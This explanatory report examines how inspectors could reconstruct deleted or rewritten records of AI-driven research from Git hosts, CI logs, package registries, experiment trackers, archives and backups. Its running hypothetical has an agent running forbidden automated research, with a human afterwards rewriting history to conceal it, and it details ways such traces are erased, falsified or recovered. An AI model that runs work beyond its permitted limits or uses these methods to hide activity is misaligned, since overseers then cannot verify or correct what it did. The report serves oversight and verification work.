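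Deleting a pull request can leave a gap in the numbering. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and issues (bug reports and tasks) in one sequence, so the inspector would see that 212 was missing between 211 and 213. Commits aren't numbered this way. A missing number could also have belonged to an issue that someone deleted or moved, but the lab should be able to explain the gap.

GitHub warns that purging old commits breaks the display of code changes in the affected pull request and in later ones built on the removed history. If many pull requests from a certain date onwards have lost this display, the inspector has reason to ask what the lab purged.

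### What reviews reveal about agents

The timeline of pull request 212 would show that the account agent-17 opened it and that Keller's account force-pushed and merged it. Each review comment also includes the type of account that posted it. If Keller had given the agent its task by assigning it an issue, the issue's history would name both of them. An inspector could then reconstruct who did what, even though D's author field reads "Maria Keller".

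Software that commits through GitHub's API can leave stronger evidence of its identity. *cursus 0.7.0* commits this way, and according to a note in its code, GitHub fills in the app's bot identity and signs the commit if the request doesn't specify an author. GitHub doesn't add these when an agent pushes with Keller's key, and the agent's pull requests appear under her account.

Unlike a push log, the discussion can also show what the code was for. The colleague might have asked, "Should one of us check the settings before the next run starts?" If the agent replied that the program was meant to run without supervision, the inspector would have direct evidence of restricted research. The exchange could also undermine Keller's explanation that she was only tidying the branch.

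Pull request records often lack the instructions behind the work. A description may summarise the task, but Keller could have typed the actual prompt into a program on her laptop. An approval proves only that somebody used the reviewer's account to approve the change. The reviewer may have read every line, glanced at the test results or asked another agent to do the review. An approval ten seconds after a 900-line change would suggest that no person read it, but an inspector can't conclude from a slow approval that somebody did.

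Rejected pull requests also deserve attention because they never reach the main branch. An inspector who reads only that branch will miss them, even if the agent ran the experiment and the lab used the result. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nachuma and Zibran, which found that force pushes were strongly associated with the rejection of agents' pull requests.

### Work that never went through review

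Review records don't cover work that nobody proposed to merge. In the original example, agent-17 pushed directly to main, so B had no pull request or discussion. A lab can prevent this by allowing changes to main only through pull requests. The inspector can then look for commits on main without a matching pull request, which would include D, and ask how they got there.

Research branches are harder to check. A researcher or an agent can write a program, run it from a private branch and delete the branch once the results are in, without asking anyone to review the code. Much exploratory research probably happens this way, because an experiment that may fail within hours is seldom worth reviewing. A rule that requires review for changes to main wouldn't cover this code, so the inspector would need records from the machines that ran it.

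## Build logs, experiment trackers and package registries

Code that nobody reviews still has to run on some machine, and the systems that test, package and run it keep their own records. A commit usually goes to a test server first. A build then packages it for other machines to install, a registry stores the package, and a training job runs it and reports to an experiment tracker.

In the original example, agent-17 pushes A, B and C straight to main on Monday. Suppose the lab tests every push and then builds a container image from it for the training cluster. A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

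### What a test server records

Programmers call this kind of automatic testing continuous integration (CI). After Monday's push, the CI server downloads the latest commit, runs the tests and saves their output in a log. GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, prints the commit hash in the log and attaches the result to that hash as a "check". The server normally tests only the newest commit of a push, so the record has C's hash and not B's. But C's files include B's program, and if a test of that program fails, the error message may quote some of its lines.

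Scheduled tests add more records. GitHub (2019) explained that when something other than a push starts a run, Actions attaches the check to the latest commit. If the lab tests main every night, these runs record C's hash four more times before Keller's force push on Friday.

These records can survive a force push even when users want them gone. In *Remove workflows older than xxx*, pierre-gautier asked GitHub for a way to remove old workflow runs (single executions of a test or build) because the planning software Jira kept showing unreachable commits that had triggered them.

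Keller could delete these records herself. According to GitHub's *Deleting a workflow run*, anyone with write access to the repository can delete a completed run. Write access is also enough to delete an artifact, which is a file saved by a run. GitHub's *Removing workflow artifacts* warns that nobody can restore a deleted artifact.

On the Enterprise plan, however, the audit log records when someone deletes a run, as GitHub (2021) announced. It also records when runs are created and completed, but those entries are available only through the API. An inspector who accepts an ordinary export could therefore see that a run was deleted but find no entry for its start.

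### How long CI records last

Until recently an inspector had more than a year to find C's hash on GitHub. Logs and artifacts expired after 90 days by default, but checks and the list of runs stayed for over 400 days. On 1 October 2026 GitHub put all of them under the same retention setting, according to GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026). The default is 90 days, and the owner of a private repository can choose anything from one day to 400. The limit also applies to results from other companies' CI services, according to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*.

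A new retention period applies only to records made after the change. If an inspector demands on day 80 that the lab preserve Monday's log, raising the period won't save it, so the lab must export a copy within ten days. Keller also can't get rid of the log early by lowering the period. She would have to delete the run, which leaves the audit entry.

Other services have shortened their log retention periods too. In *Advanced warning*, Bitrise announced that it would keep build logs for 90 days instead of 365 from 31 March 2026, explaining that 99% of accesses happen within 90 days. In April, Heroku (2026) started deleting build and CI logs more than a year old. CircleCI's retention period depends on what the customer pays, according to its *Cloud Data Retention Policy and Settings*. GitLab still keeps job logs on its cloud service indefinitely unless someone erases them, although it has been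 designing limits to shrink its database.

| Service | Record | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Logs, artifacts, checks, runs | 90 days |
| GitLab.com | Job logs | no expiry |
| GitLab.com | Artifacts | 30 days |
| CircleCI | Build data | 90 days, 180 days or 2 years, by plan |
| CircleCI | Artifacts | 30 days |
| Bitrise | Logs and test results | 90 days |
| Heroku | Build and CI logs | 1 year |

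Bitrise's figure is reasonable for developers, who mostly want to know why a recent build failed. An inspector looking six months later belongs to the other 1%, and none of these companies set its defaults with inspectors in mind.

### From the commit to the image

When the tests pass, the build turns C into a container image and sends it to a registry. The registry identifies the image by its digest, a hash of its contents. The digest doesn't contain the commit hash, so something else has to connect the two. Build tools do this in several ways:

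- Container images have a standard label, `org.opencontainers.image.revision`, for the hash of the source commit.
- The compiler for the Go language can write the commit hash into the finished program, with a note on whether the developer had uncommitted changes.
- Rust's packaging tool adds a small file with the hash to each package, and the JavaScript tool npm can put it in the package's registry entry.
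- Python projects that use the tool setuptools-scm can have the start of the hash in the version number, as in `1.4.dev2+g3f9a1c2`.

Anyone who controls the build can omit or falsify these labels. They are still useful in practice because they are included in every copy of the package, and a developer cleaning up a branch's history is unlikely to think of the version number on an image built days earlier.

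An image also has a tag, a readable name such as `train:latest`, which works much like a branch name. When the CI server builds D on Friday, it moves the tag to the new image. Monday's image stays in the registry without a tag, and anyone who knows its digest can still download it until the registry deletes it.

### What registries allow people to delete

Public package registries restrict deletion because other people's software depends on the packages they hold. In March 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package, from the npm registry, and builds failed around the world until npm restored it. Under npm's present policy, an owner can remove a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package depends on it. After that, the package must also have only one owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can use the same name and version number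 again, so a removed version leaves a permanent gap.

PyPI, the Python registry, lets an owner delete a release but not upload a different file under the old filename. Owners can also "yank" a release, which marks it for installers to skip but leaves the file available for download. GitHub's package registry lets an owner restore a deleted package within 30 days if nobody has taken its name.

These rules cover what a lab publishes, such as the libraries its customers use. Research code like B would go to a private registry, where the lab sets the rules. A common one is to delete untagged images after a few weeks to save storage, which would remove Monday's image even if nobody meant to hide it. An agreement that limits automated research would have to exempt from this cleanup any image that has run on the training cluster.

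### Recovering removed code from a package

If Monday's image survives, it probably contains B's program in full, because most AI research code is in Python and Python images usually include the source files as plain text. An image is also a stack of layers. If one build step copies in a file and a later step deletes it, the running program can no longer access the file, but it remains in the lower layer and anyone with the image can extract it.

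Compiled files can preserve data that a developer has removed from the source. In 2024 the security company JFrog found a GitHub access token in a public container image. It belonged to Ee Durbin, an administrator of PyPI, and gave access to the repositories of the Python language. Durbin had put the token in a source file for a test and then removed it, but Python had already saved a compiled copy of the file with the token in it. The build put that copy in the image with the cleaned source. The image was public from March 2023 or earlier until June 2024. Durbin revoked the token when JFrog reported it and found no sign of misuse.

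*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) reports secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 images from the public registry Docker Hub and thousands of privately run registries. These secrets included 52,107 private keys. CI logs can also expose secrets. In 2022 the security company Aqua reported that anyone could read more than 770 million old logs of the CI service Travis CI through its API, and that a sample of them contained about 73,000 tokens and other credentials.

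A file can be in the package but missing from the repository even if nobody rewrote the history. In the attack on the compression tool xz, discovered in 2024, the attacker put a malicious build script in the release archives and never committed it to the repository. Builds also routinely generate files. The inspector needs to know which commit the image came from, and a label that anyone could have typed is weak evidence of that.

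### Signed build provenance

Build provenance is a statement of how a build produced a file and from what source. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open project for securing the steps of software production. Each statement contains the file's digest, called the subject, and claims about the file, such as the repository, the commit hash and the build instructions. A signature covers both, so nobody can attach the claims to a different file or change the commit hash without invalidating the signature.

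The value of the signature depends on who makes it. SLSA, a standard that grew out of Google's internal practice, distinguishes three build levels:

| Level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Anyone in the build process can write false provenance |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs it | A developer may be able to interfere from inside the build |
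| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The people who run the service can still cheat |

GitHub's version, artifact attestations, reaches level 2 by default, and GitHub says it can reach level 3 if the company keeps its build instructions in a shared, controlled workflow. GitHub vouches for the identity of the workflow run, a certificate authority issues a certificate valid for minutes, and the run uses it to sign the statement, so the developer needs no long-lived key. Signatures also go into a public log, but only if the repository is public.

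If the lab had turned this on, a signed statement from Monday would link C to the image's digest. Keller couldn't alter that statement on Friday, and an inspector with the image could check it without trusting her. The inspector would then have a file containing B's program, along with good evidence that the lab's repository had once contained it.

The signature would not show who wrote B. The certificate names the repository and the workflow, but it has no field for the account that pushed. It links to the workflow run, where GitHub lists the account, but by default that page is gone after 90 days. A signature also does not show that the code is safe, that anybody reviewed it, or that the cluster ever ran the image.

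A missing attestation also means little, because teams have to add the signing step to their builds and few experiments need it. If the lab runs its own build service, the people who can still cheat at level 3 are the lab's own staff.

### Training runs and experiment trackers

Commit C contains settings that B's program found, so the program must have run before Monday's push. The training runs therefore probably left the oldest record of B outside the agent's own machine.

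The software that allocates a cluster's machines also keeps some of these records. Kubernetes, a widely used example, lists the digest of each image it runs but by default deletes its log of events after an hour. Slurm, common on research clusters, keeps each job's user, times and machines in a database indefinitely unless an administrator sets an expiry. It can also store the script that started the job if an administrator enables this. Neither system records a commit hash automatically.

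Experiment trackers do. A tracker is a service to which a training program sends its settings and results, so that researchers can compare hundreds of runs and repeat the good ones. To repeat a run they need to know exactly which code it used. Weights & Biases (W&B), one of the best-known trackers, therefore collects the repository's address and the latest commit hash when a run starts, according to Weights & Biases' *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*. The run's page also shows the command that launched it. For one of the runs that B's program started, the entry might include:

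```
account   agent-17
commit    B
command   python search.py --max-runs 200
started   Sunday, 02:14
```

The push log and the CI log have only C's hash. The tracker has B's directly, and possibly 200 times.

Researchers often start runs before committing their latest changes, so Weights & Biases can save uncommitted changes in a file called `diff.patch`. According to Weights & Biases' *Settings*, it can also compare the code with the latest commit on the server's copy of the branch. This comparison is more useful here because the agent had committed B on Sunday but not pushed it, so the difference from the server's version would be the text of B's program.

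Neptune, another tracker, saved both comparisons by default, along with the commit's author, date and message, according to its *Enable or disable Git tracking*. Such comparisons leave out files that Git isn't yet tracking, so they would miss a new script that the agent ran before adding it to Git. W&B can save a copy of all the code, which would include the script, but teams have to turn that on.

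Weights & Biases' documentation is unclear about what W&B saves by default. *Save and diff code* says it saves only the commit hash. *How do I log metrics without saving my code?* says it logs code by default, and that a single environment variable turns off both the hash and the diff. A lab worried about its secrets might well have set that variable for everyone, so an inspector should check a sample of actual runs before relying on this record.

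The training program supplies all of this information, and a W&B setting lets the user replace the detected commit hash with any value, much as a user can set the author field in a commit. But somebody would have to falsify the hash before the run, when the researchers still need it to reproduce their results. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, advises them to commit everything before launching so that the recorded hash points to a clean state. In a lab that follows such advice, the tracker would be reliable evidence of a later rewrite.

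### Agents in the tracker

W&B offers service accounts for automated jobs, which would distinguish an agent's runs from a person's. But a job using a service account can also name a human user, and W&B then attributes the run to that person, according to Weights & Biases' *How do I log runs launched by continuous integration or internal tools?*. Keller's name on a run therefore does not prove that she launched it.

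The timing of runs, like that of pushes, can show that a program was at work but not what kind. An ordinary search algorithm also starts runs seconds apart all night, and W&B has such searches built in, called "sweeps". The word "agent" in W&B's records can also mislead, since a "sweep agent" or "launch agent" is just a process that starts jobs.

The tracker has also had an AI agent, ARIA, since June 2026. Riley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases* that ARIA can form hypotheses, launch experiments, evaluate the results and recommend the next step around the clock. This is close to what the hypothetical agreement forbids. ARIA submits its experiments through a job queue that somebody at the lab must first connect to the cluster. In an example in Weights & Biases' *Use ARIA for autoresearch*, it tells the user to connect the queue with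 a service account's key instead of a personal one. If a lab follows that advice, the queue's jobs will be under a separate account.

### Deleting a run

A W&B user who deletes runs from a project can recover them for seven days, according to Weights & Biases' *How can I recover deleted runs?*. If the user also chooses to delete the saved files, including copies of the code, those are lost immediately. Trying to reuse a deleted run's ID produces an error, according to Weights & Biases' *Delete runs*. An inspector who has found a run's ID in a chat message or a job script could therefore try to reuse it and learn from the error that the run once existed.

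The audit log records each deletion, but customers of the shared cloud service get the log only on an Enterprise plan. Weights & Biases lists the account, network address, project and time among the possible fields, but no field for the run. The inspector might learn that Keller's account deleted a batch of runs on Friday evening, but not which ones. Creating a run is also not on the list of logged actions, so the log can't show how many runs there should be.

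Another copy may be on the machine that did the training. By default, the W&B software writes the run's data to a local file as well as sending it to the server. Deleting the run in the browser does not delete that file. The file won't last long on a cluster that wipes its disks after each job, but training jobs often write to shared storage, where it could remain for years.

### Who owns the trackers

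CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI training, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases (W&B) in May 2025. If a lab uses both services, one outside company may hold the records of its experiments and of the machines they ran on. That would be convenient for an inspector, although CoreWeave would be reluctant to offend such large customers. If the lab runs W&B on its own servers, CoreWeave may have nothing to hand over. MLflow, an open-source tracker that the data company Databricks started, can also record the commit hash, and whoever runs the server holds its records.

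Neptune now belongs to OpenAI, which announced the purchase in December 2025 and planned to build Neptune's tools deep into its training systems (OpenAI, 2025). According to TechInformed, OpenAI was already using them to monitor training runs for GPT-scale models. Neptune's hosted service closed on 6 March 2026, and Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* states that all stored data was permanently deleted. Neptune had promised customers that none of their content would go to OpenAI.

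The deletion protected those customers from a competitor, but it also destroyed every commit hash and code comparison they had not exported in the three months after the announcement. An inspector examining OpenAI's own runs can no longer turn to Neptune as an independent company.

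## Forks, mirrors, backups and public archives

Neptune's customers lost their unexported records because Neptune had the only copy, but source code usually exists in more than one place. Developers clone a repository to work on it, administrators copy it to other servers, and archives collect it if it is public. Whether one of these copies still contains B after Keller's force push depends mainly on how the copy updates.

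### How each kind of copy updates

A mirror is a copy on another server that automatically updates to match the original. If the lab has a mirror that updates every hour, the mirror's main branch also points to D by 19:00 on Friday. B and C stay in its storage as unreachable commits until a cleanup deletes them.

KDE, a group that develops free desktop software, nearly lost about 1,500 repositories in 2013. A fault damaged files on the main server, and the mirrors, which were designed to copy that server, copied the damage. The administrators recovered the code only because one other server still had an intact copy.

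GitHub also keeps several synchronised copies (replicas) of each repository. The Nixpkgs core team (2025), who maintain a very large collection of software build recipes, reported that failing maintenance jobs had made it hard for their repository's replicas to agree. Replicas protect against a broken disk but not against a force push, because all of them have to agree on where each branch points.

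An ordinary clone changes only when its user asks for an update. When a colleague who cloned the repository on Monday fetches again, Git reports a "forced update", but their own main branch stays at C until they reset it or delete the clone. A GitHub fork also stays unchanged until its owner synchronises it with the original.

A backup keeps the state of its date until it expires, and an archive keeps every state it has collected.

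| Copy | After Friday's force push | How it can lose B |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | main moves to D at the next update | Routine cleanup |
| Clone | The user's own main stays at C | The user resets or deletes it |
| Fork | main stays at C | The owner synchronises or deletes it |
| Backup | Snapshots from that week still have C | The snapshots expire |
| Archive | Earlier visits still have C | The archive's staff remove it |

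Whether a mirror preserves the old history can depend on its settings. GitLab, for example, lets administrators choose whether a mirror overwrites a branch that has diverged from the original. Two mirrors of the same repository may therefore have different histories, and an inspector needs to ask how each copy was configured during the week in question.

### How GitHub stores forks

GitHub keeps a project and its forks in a "repository network" with shared storage, so a new fork of a huge project takes up little extra space. Each repository in the network has its own branches, but they all draw on the same pool of commits. In 2024, Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, showed that anyone with a commit's hash could open it through other repositories in the network, even if it had never been on their branches. Leon described three ways in which this exposes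 code that its owner considers deleted or private:

- A user forks a public repository, commits something to the fork and deletes the fork. The commit is still available through the original repository.
- The owner of a public repository adds commits that no fork has copied, then deletes the repository. GitHub makes one of the forks the new root of the network, and the commits are available through that fork.
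- A company develops a tool in a private repository and makes a private fork for features it wants to keep to itself. When it publishes the original, the commits already in the private fork become available through the public repository. Later commits to the fork stay private, because publication splits the network in two.

Leon searched three frequently forked repositories of a large AI company and found 40 working API keys in deleted forks. At another technology company, an employee had committed a key with wide access to the company's GitHub repositories. The company deleted the repository, but Leon could still read the key through a fork.

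Leon reported the findings to GitHub and writes that the company knew about the behaviour and had designed it that way. GitHub's documentation already explained what happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility. Leon accepted that GitHub had been open about the design but objected that most users reasonably expect a private repository to be private. The design was still in place in 2025, when researchers opened dropped commits by hash, and in 2026, when GitHub disabled more than 8,000 forks of one project as a single network.

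GitHub sometimes cleans up old objects and deletes sensitive ones on request, so Leon's claim that the data remains available "forever" is too strong. The shared storage is also less useful for recovering private code. Outsiders can't open commits in a private network, and when someone deletes a private repository, GitHub deletes its private forks too. If the hypothetical lab's repository is private, one deletion could remove both the original and a colleague's fork from the site.

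Shared storage also makes it easier to plant false evidence. A stranger could fork one of the lab's public repositories, commit a program for automated research under the name "Maria Keller", and open that commit at the lab's web address. GitHub warns that the commit belongs to no branch of the repository and may come from a fork, but it would show the same warning for a commit that Keller really had removed. Before relying on a commit found this way, an inspector needs a record showing that somebody pushed it to the lab's repository.

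### The public events feed and GH Archive

GitHub itself publishes such a record for public repositories. Its events feed lists activity as it happens, and anyone can read it without an account. The entry for a push gives the account, the branch, the time and the hashes before and after the push, much like an entry in the activity view. If the example repository were public, anyone could look up Keller's push from C to D.

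GitHub let users query the past 90 days of the feed until January 2025, when it cut this to 30 days, according to its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024). But GH Archive, a project started by the developer Ilya Grigorik, saves the feed and publishes it in hourly files going back to 2011. Deleting a repository from GitHub doesn't affect these files. Leon put the data since 2015 at 26 terabytes and the cost of searching all of it through Google's BigQuery at about $170.

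GH Archive contains hashes but no source code. The security researcher Sharon Brizinov combined it with GitHub's habit of keeping dropped commits. In 2025, Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, described a search for passwords and keys that developers had tried to erase. A developer who notices a password in the latest commit will often move the branch back by one commit and force-push. This adds nothing new, so the feed's entry for the push had an empty list of commits. Brizinov called it a "zero-commit" push and searched in four steps:

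1. Select every push since 2020 with an empty list of commits.
2. Read the hash from before the push, which normally identifies a dropped commit.
3. Fetch that commit from GitHub, along with its ancestors, in case the push dropped several.
4. Search them with TruffleHog, a program that looks for passwords and keys and checks whether they still work.

Brizinov reports finding thousands of working secrets and earning about $25,000 in rewards from the companies affected. Leon, writing a week later for the company that sponsored the research, reports hundreds. Neither gives an exact count. One of the secrets was a token with administrator access to every repository of Istio, which Google, IBM and other large companies use to manage traffic between programs. An attacker could have used it to alter Istio's code or delete the project. The maintainers revoked the token soon after Brizinov's report.

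The age of the material matters more to an inspector than the number of secrets. Brizinov needed only the hash in GH Archive to open a commit that somebody had dropped ten years earlier. The archive has about 15 million zero-commit pushes, according to Leon.

The filter would still miss Keller's push. She replaced B and C with a new commit, D, so the list of commits would have contained D. The filter also misses force-pushes made after a developer amends, squashes or rebases. Brizinov's method works well for passwords deleted in a panic, but somebody hiding research would probably replace the old commits with a plausible one. The method doesn't cover deleted branches, private repositories or periods when GH Archive failed to record the feed. Leon also found that some of the "dropped" commits were still in the repository's normal history.

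To catch Keller, an inspector would take the two hashes from each push and use Git to check whether the old commit is an ancestor of the new one. C isn't an ancestor of D, so the push must have been forced. This takes much longer than filtering for empty lists, because the inspector has to fetch commits for every push. The check also fails if GitHub no longer has C, though a missing commit would be a reason to look further.

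*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* counts force pushes without fetching anything. It puts each branch's pushes in order and counts a force push wherever the "before" hash differs from the "after" hash of the previous push, which gives a total of 166.7 million. The method assumes that Friday's entry would give A as the "before" hash. By Leon's account it would give C, the commit that main actually pointed to, and the sequence would have no break. The two descriptions can't both be right, and Leon's is supported by the fact that Leon and Brizinov used the field to retrieve dropped commits. Many of the breaks may therefore come from pushes missing from the archive, which makes the 166.7 million figure doubtful.

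### What GitHub has removed from the feed

Until October 2025, the feed listed up to 20 commits for each push, with their hashes, messages and author names. Monday's entry would have listed A, B and C, so GH Archive would still have had B's hash and message even if every copy of B had disappeared.

GitHub (2025) announced that it would drop "commit summaries and counts" from the feed on 7 October 2025 because looking them up slowed the feed. The change took effect, and *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* reports that the 2026 files have no lists of commits, though they still have the hashes before and after each push. The software company Harness, which had relied on the lists to measure developers' work, later had to collect missing commits from October to early January.

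Monday's entry would now contain C's hash but not B's. It would also lack a commit count, so an inspector couldn't filter for zero-commit pushes, and Brizinov's search therefore doesn't work on anything newer than October 2025. GitHub told users that the change lost no data because they could still request each commit's details separately. That is true only while GitHub has the commit. Unlike the old feed, the new one preserves no description of a commit that someone has purged.

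An inspector can partly make up for this by fetching every new commit as soon as it appears in the feed. GitHub says that entries used to take up to eight hours to appear and now appear almost immediately, so a program watching a lab's public repositories would have a good chance of copying C before anyone removed it.

World of Code, a research database, periodically fetches public repositories and never deletes a commit it has collected. According to *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, the database has 53% of the 1.12 billion commits mentioned in GH Archive. Some of the missing commits were too recent to be included in its last fetch. An inspector with a hash from GH Archive would have a roughly even chance of finding the code in World of Code, without help from GitHub or the lab.

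### Software Heritage

Software Heritage is the largest public archive of source code. The French research institute Inria launched it in 2016, and it now covers more than 443 million repositories, according to *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026). Its software regularly visits each repository, stores the commits and files, and records a snapshot that lists all the branches and the commits they point to. A later visit adds a new snapshot and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

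Suppose Software Heritage visited the example repository on Wednesday and again on Sunday. Wednesday's snapshot leads to C and from there to B, with the full text of the agent's program. Sunday's leads to D, and comparing the two shows that B and C have disappeared. Software Heritage's commit identifiers are compatible with Git's, so an inspector can also take a hash found in GH Archive and look it up in Software Heritage. The two archives are useful together because Software Heritage has the code but only the author name written in the commit, and GH Archive records which account pushed it.

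In their 2025 study, Rapaport and colleagues made this comparison for the whole archive. The August 2024 version they used covered more than 310 million repositories and packages. They excluded 199 million that Software Heritage had visited only once, because there was nothing to compare, and a small number that didn't use Git. In the remaining 111 million, they looked for commits that were in one snapshot and missing from the next. They found at least one such commit in 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1%.

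The study gives two much larger totals, and it is easy to confuse them.

| What the study counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Repositories with altered history | 1.22 million |
| Root commits, the oldest altered commits, which someone changed directly | 8.7 million |
| Alterations across all branches | 12.5 billion |

The last total is about 1,440 times the number of root commits. It appears to count every missing commit on every branch, including those replaced only because an earlier commit changed. The 8.7 million root commits are therefore a better guide to how often people edited something.

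Main branches account for 11.4% of the alterations, compared with 38% for pull request branches. These percentages count alterations, and a single rewrite can produce thousands, so they don't show what share of projects rewrote their main branch. In repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), the share on main branches falls to 1.8%. A rewritten main branch is therefore fairly unusual in a popular project, and an inspector could reasonably ask about each one.

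Rapaport and colleagues also sorted the root commits by what had changed. In 13.3% of them, the files stayed the same and only details such as the date or message changed. The author field changed in 667,424 of these. Many of those edits were probably corrections to a name or email address, but the same kind of edit would put Keller's name on an agent's work. The study couldn't detect a change of author when the files had also changed, as in D.

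### Why the archive misses short-lived commits

The 1.1% is a minimum, because Software Heritage records only what is there when it visits. If it had visited the example repository only on the Sunday before and the Sunday after, it would never have collected B or C. The second snapshot would contain all the commits from the first, plus A and D.

If an archive visits a repository every T days and a commit stays on a branch for L days, with L shorter than T, the estimated chance that the archive collects the commit is L/T. B was on main for about four days, so the chance that the archive collected it is 4/30, or 13%, with monthly visits and 4/7, or 57%, with weekly visits. The archive will almost never collect a commit that is removed from a branch within an hour.

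Rapaport and colleagues point out that several rewrites between two archive visits look like one, and that a rewrite can disappear if someone reverses it before the next visit. They knew of no dataset that archived enough public code in near real time to avoid these problems. More frequent visits to popular repositories may partly explain why they found altered history in 3.4% of repositories with 100 to 999 stars but only 0.3% of those with one star or none.

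The archive's coverage has improved. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on altered tags, found 328 million repositories with at least two snapshots by October 2025 and only 74 million with one. It identified 10.2 million alterations, nearly all deletions. The archive had also captured the effects of an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component many projects use in their automated tests. On 14 March 2025, 346 tags in a copy of that repository moved to the same malicious commit. Anyone looking only at the current repository would have seen ordinary version numbers.

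The follow-up also shows that an archive can produce false alarms. The researchers discarded about 5 million apparent alterations from before 23 February 2016, which the archive's operators confirmed were errors in the archive. A commit may be missing from a snapshot because of an archive error, so an inspector should check with the archive's staff before accusing a lab.

Anyone can ask Software Heritage to visit a public repository immediately. An inspector could request a daily snapshot of each of a lab's public repositories. These snapshots would almost certainly capture a commit that lasted four days. The lab couldn't delete the snapshots itself. It could send a takedown request, but the archive's staff would decide whether to comply, and the request would draw attention to the code.

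### Backups

Public archives don't include private repositories, where the lab would keep code like B. The most complete copies of those repositories are usually the lab's own backups. Companies make backups in case a disk fails or someone deletes the wrong folder, so they cover nearly everything, including work that nobody expected to matter.

A common schedule is to take a snapshot every night, keep it for 30 days, and keep the one from the first of each month for a year. If the lab's backup runs at 02:00, the four snapshots from Tuesday to Friday contain C on the main branch. Each expires after 30 days unless it was taken on the first of the month. Many servers keep less. GitHub's Backup Utilities, which backs up Enterprise Server, retains ten snapshots by default. If the lab runs it every hour, the oldest copy is from ten hours ago.

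Whether a backup contains B also depends on how the backup program copies the repository. A program that clones it gets only commits reachable from a branch or tag, so Saturday's backup won't contain B. A program that copies the server's disk also gets unreachable commits, so B may be in every backup until the server cleans up its storage, which could be years later.

A backup of the whole server also includes the host's database and may include its logs. Tuesday's snapshot could therefore still contain the entry for agent-17's push on Monday, long after the live server has deleted it. Only this kind of copy could give an inspector both the full text of B and the account that pushed it. A backup of the Git repositories alone includes B's author field but not the pushing account.

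#### Write-once storage

Backup administrators can normally delete backups, but write-once storage prevents this for a fixed period. Amazon S3's Object Lock, for example, has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody at the customer's company, including the account owner, can delete or overwrite the file or shorten its lock period. The customer can remove it early only by closing the entire Amazon account.

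Companies mostly protect backups from deletion as a defense against ransomware, since an intruder who encrypts the live data will also try to destroy the backups. The same protection would work equally well against a lab administrator told by management to delete last month's snapshots.

A lab could defeat compliance mode by destroying an encryption key. Backups are usually encrypted, and the lock covers the encrypted file but not necessarily the key. Without the key, the file would survive but nobody could read it. An agreement that requires write-once backups would therefore also have to specify who holds a copy of the key. Giving a copy to an outside organisation would protect the evidence but create a serious security risk, because the key would open all of the lab's code. One compromise is to split the key so that neither the lab nor the outside organisation can use its part alone, provided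 the lab can't destroy the outside part.

A lock also protects only the data that reaches the storage. The lab could leave its research repositories out of the backup, or set the lock to expire after seven days. An inspector can check for both by reading the configuration and comparing the list of repositories on the server with the list in the latest snapshot.

#### What restoring a backup involves

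Getting one commit out of a backup can take days. Loading an old snapshot onto the live server would overwrite the lab's current work, so somebody has to set up a separate server with enough disk space and a compatible version of the host's software, supply the encryption key and load the data there. In an incremental backup, each snapshot contains only what changed since the last one. Restoring it requires the last full copy and every later increment up to the chosen date, and one missing increment can make the rest unusable.

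Backups also fail without anybody noticing. In January 2017 a GitLab engineer accidentally deleted the main database of the company's public service. Staff discovered that several of their backup methods hadn't been working. They recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made for a test about six hours earlier. Restoring it took some 18 hours, and the company permanently lost the changes made between the copy and the deletion. An inspector who intends to rely on a lab's backups should ask to see a successful restoration before any dispute arises.

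Once the restored server is running, the search is quick. The inspector lists the commit at the tip of each branch in the snapshot and checks whether the live repository still has it. In the example, C is in Thursday's snapshot but not in the live history. If its hash matches the one in a push log, the lab can't plausibly argue that the backup of C is corrupt or altered.

### Open releases and leaks

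GH Archive and Software Heritage cover only what a frontier lab has published, such as libraries, tools for customers and code that accompanies research papers. The programs that train its main models are normally private. Even a published repository may not reveal its past, because a lab can copy the finished files into a new repository and publish them as a single commit. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* notes that if a repository becomes public after a rewrite, GH Archive has no record of the rewrite.

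Leon's private-fork case is an exception. If a lab develops a tool privately, keeps an internal fork and then publishes the original, it may expose the fork's earlier commits without realising. An inspector could look for them by trying short hashes, but the lab can avoid this exposure by publishing from a new repository.

Private code can also become public by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of its coding agent Claude Code on the npm registry with a debugging file of about 60 megabytes. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files with 500,000 lines of code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the leak, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data or credentials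 were exposed. Fortune (2026) reports a similar exposure of an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, after which Anthropic removed the software and took down the code.

Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, explains that many of the 2026 copies Anthropic reported to GitHub in copyright notices were forks. In 2014, GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* that copyright owners would have to identify each fork separately, because forks can differ from the original. The rule in 2026 was less demanding for large networks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled the whole network of over 8,100 repositories because it had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic claimed that most of them infringed to the same extent.

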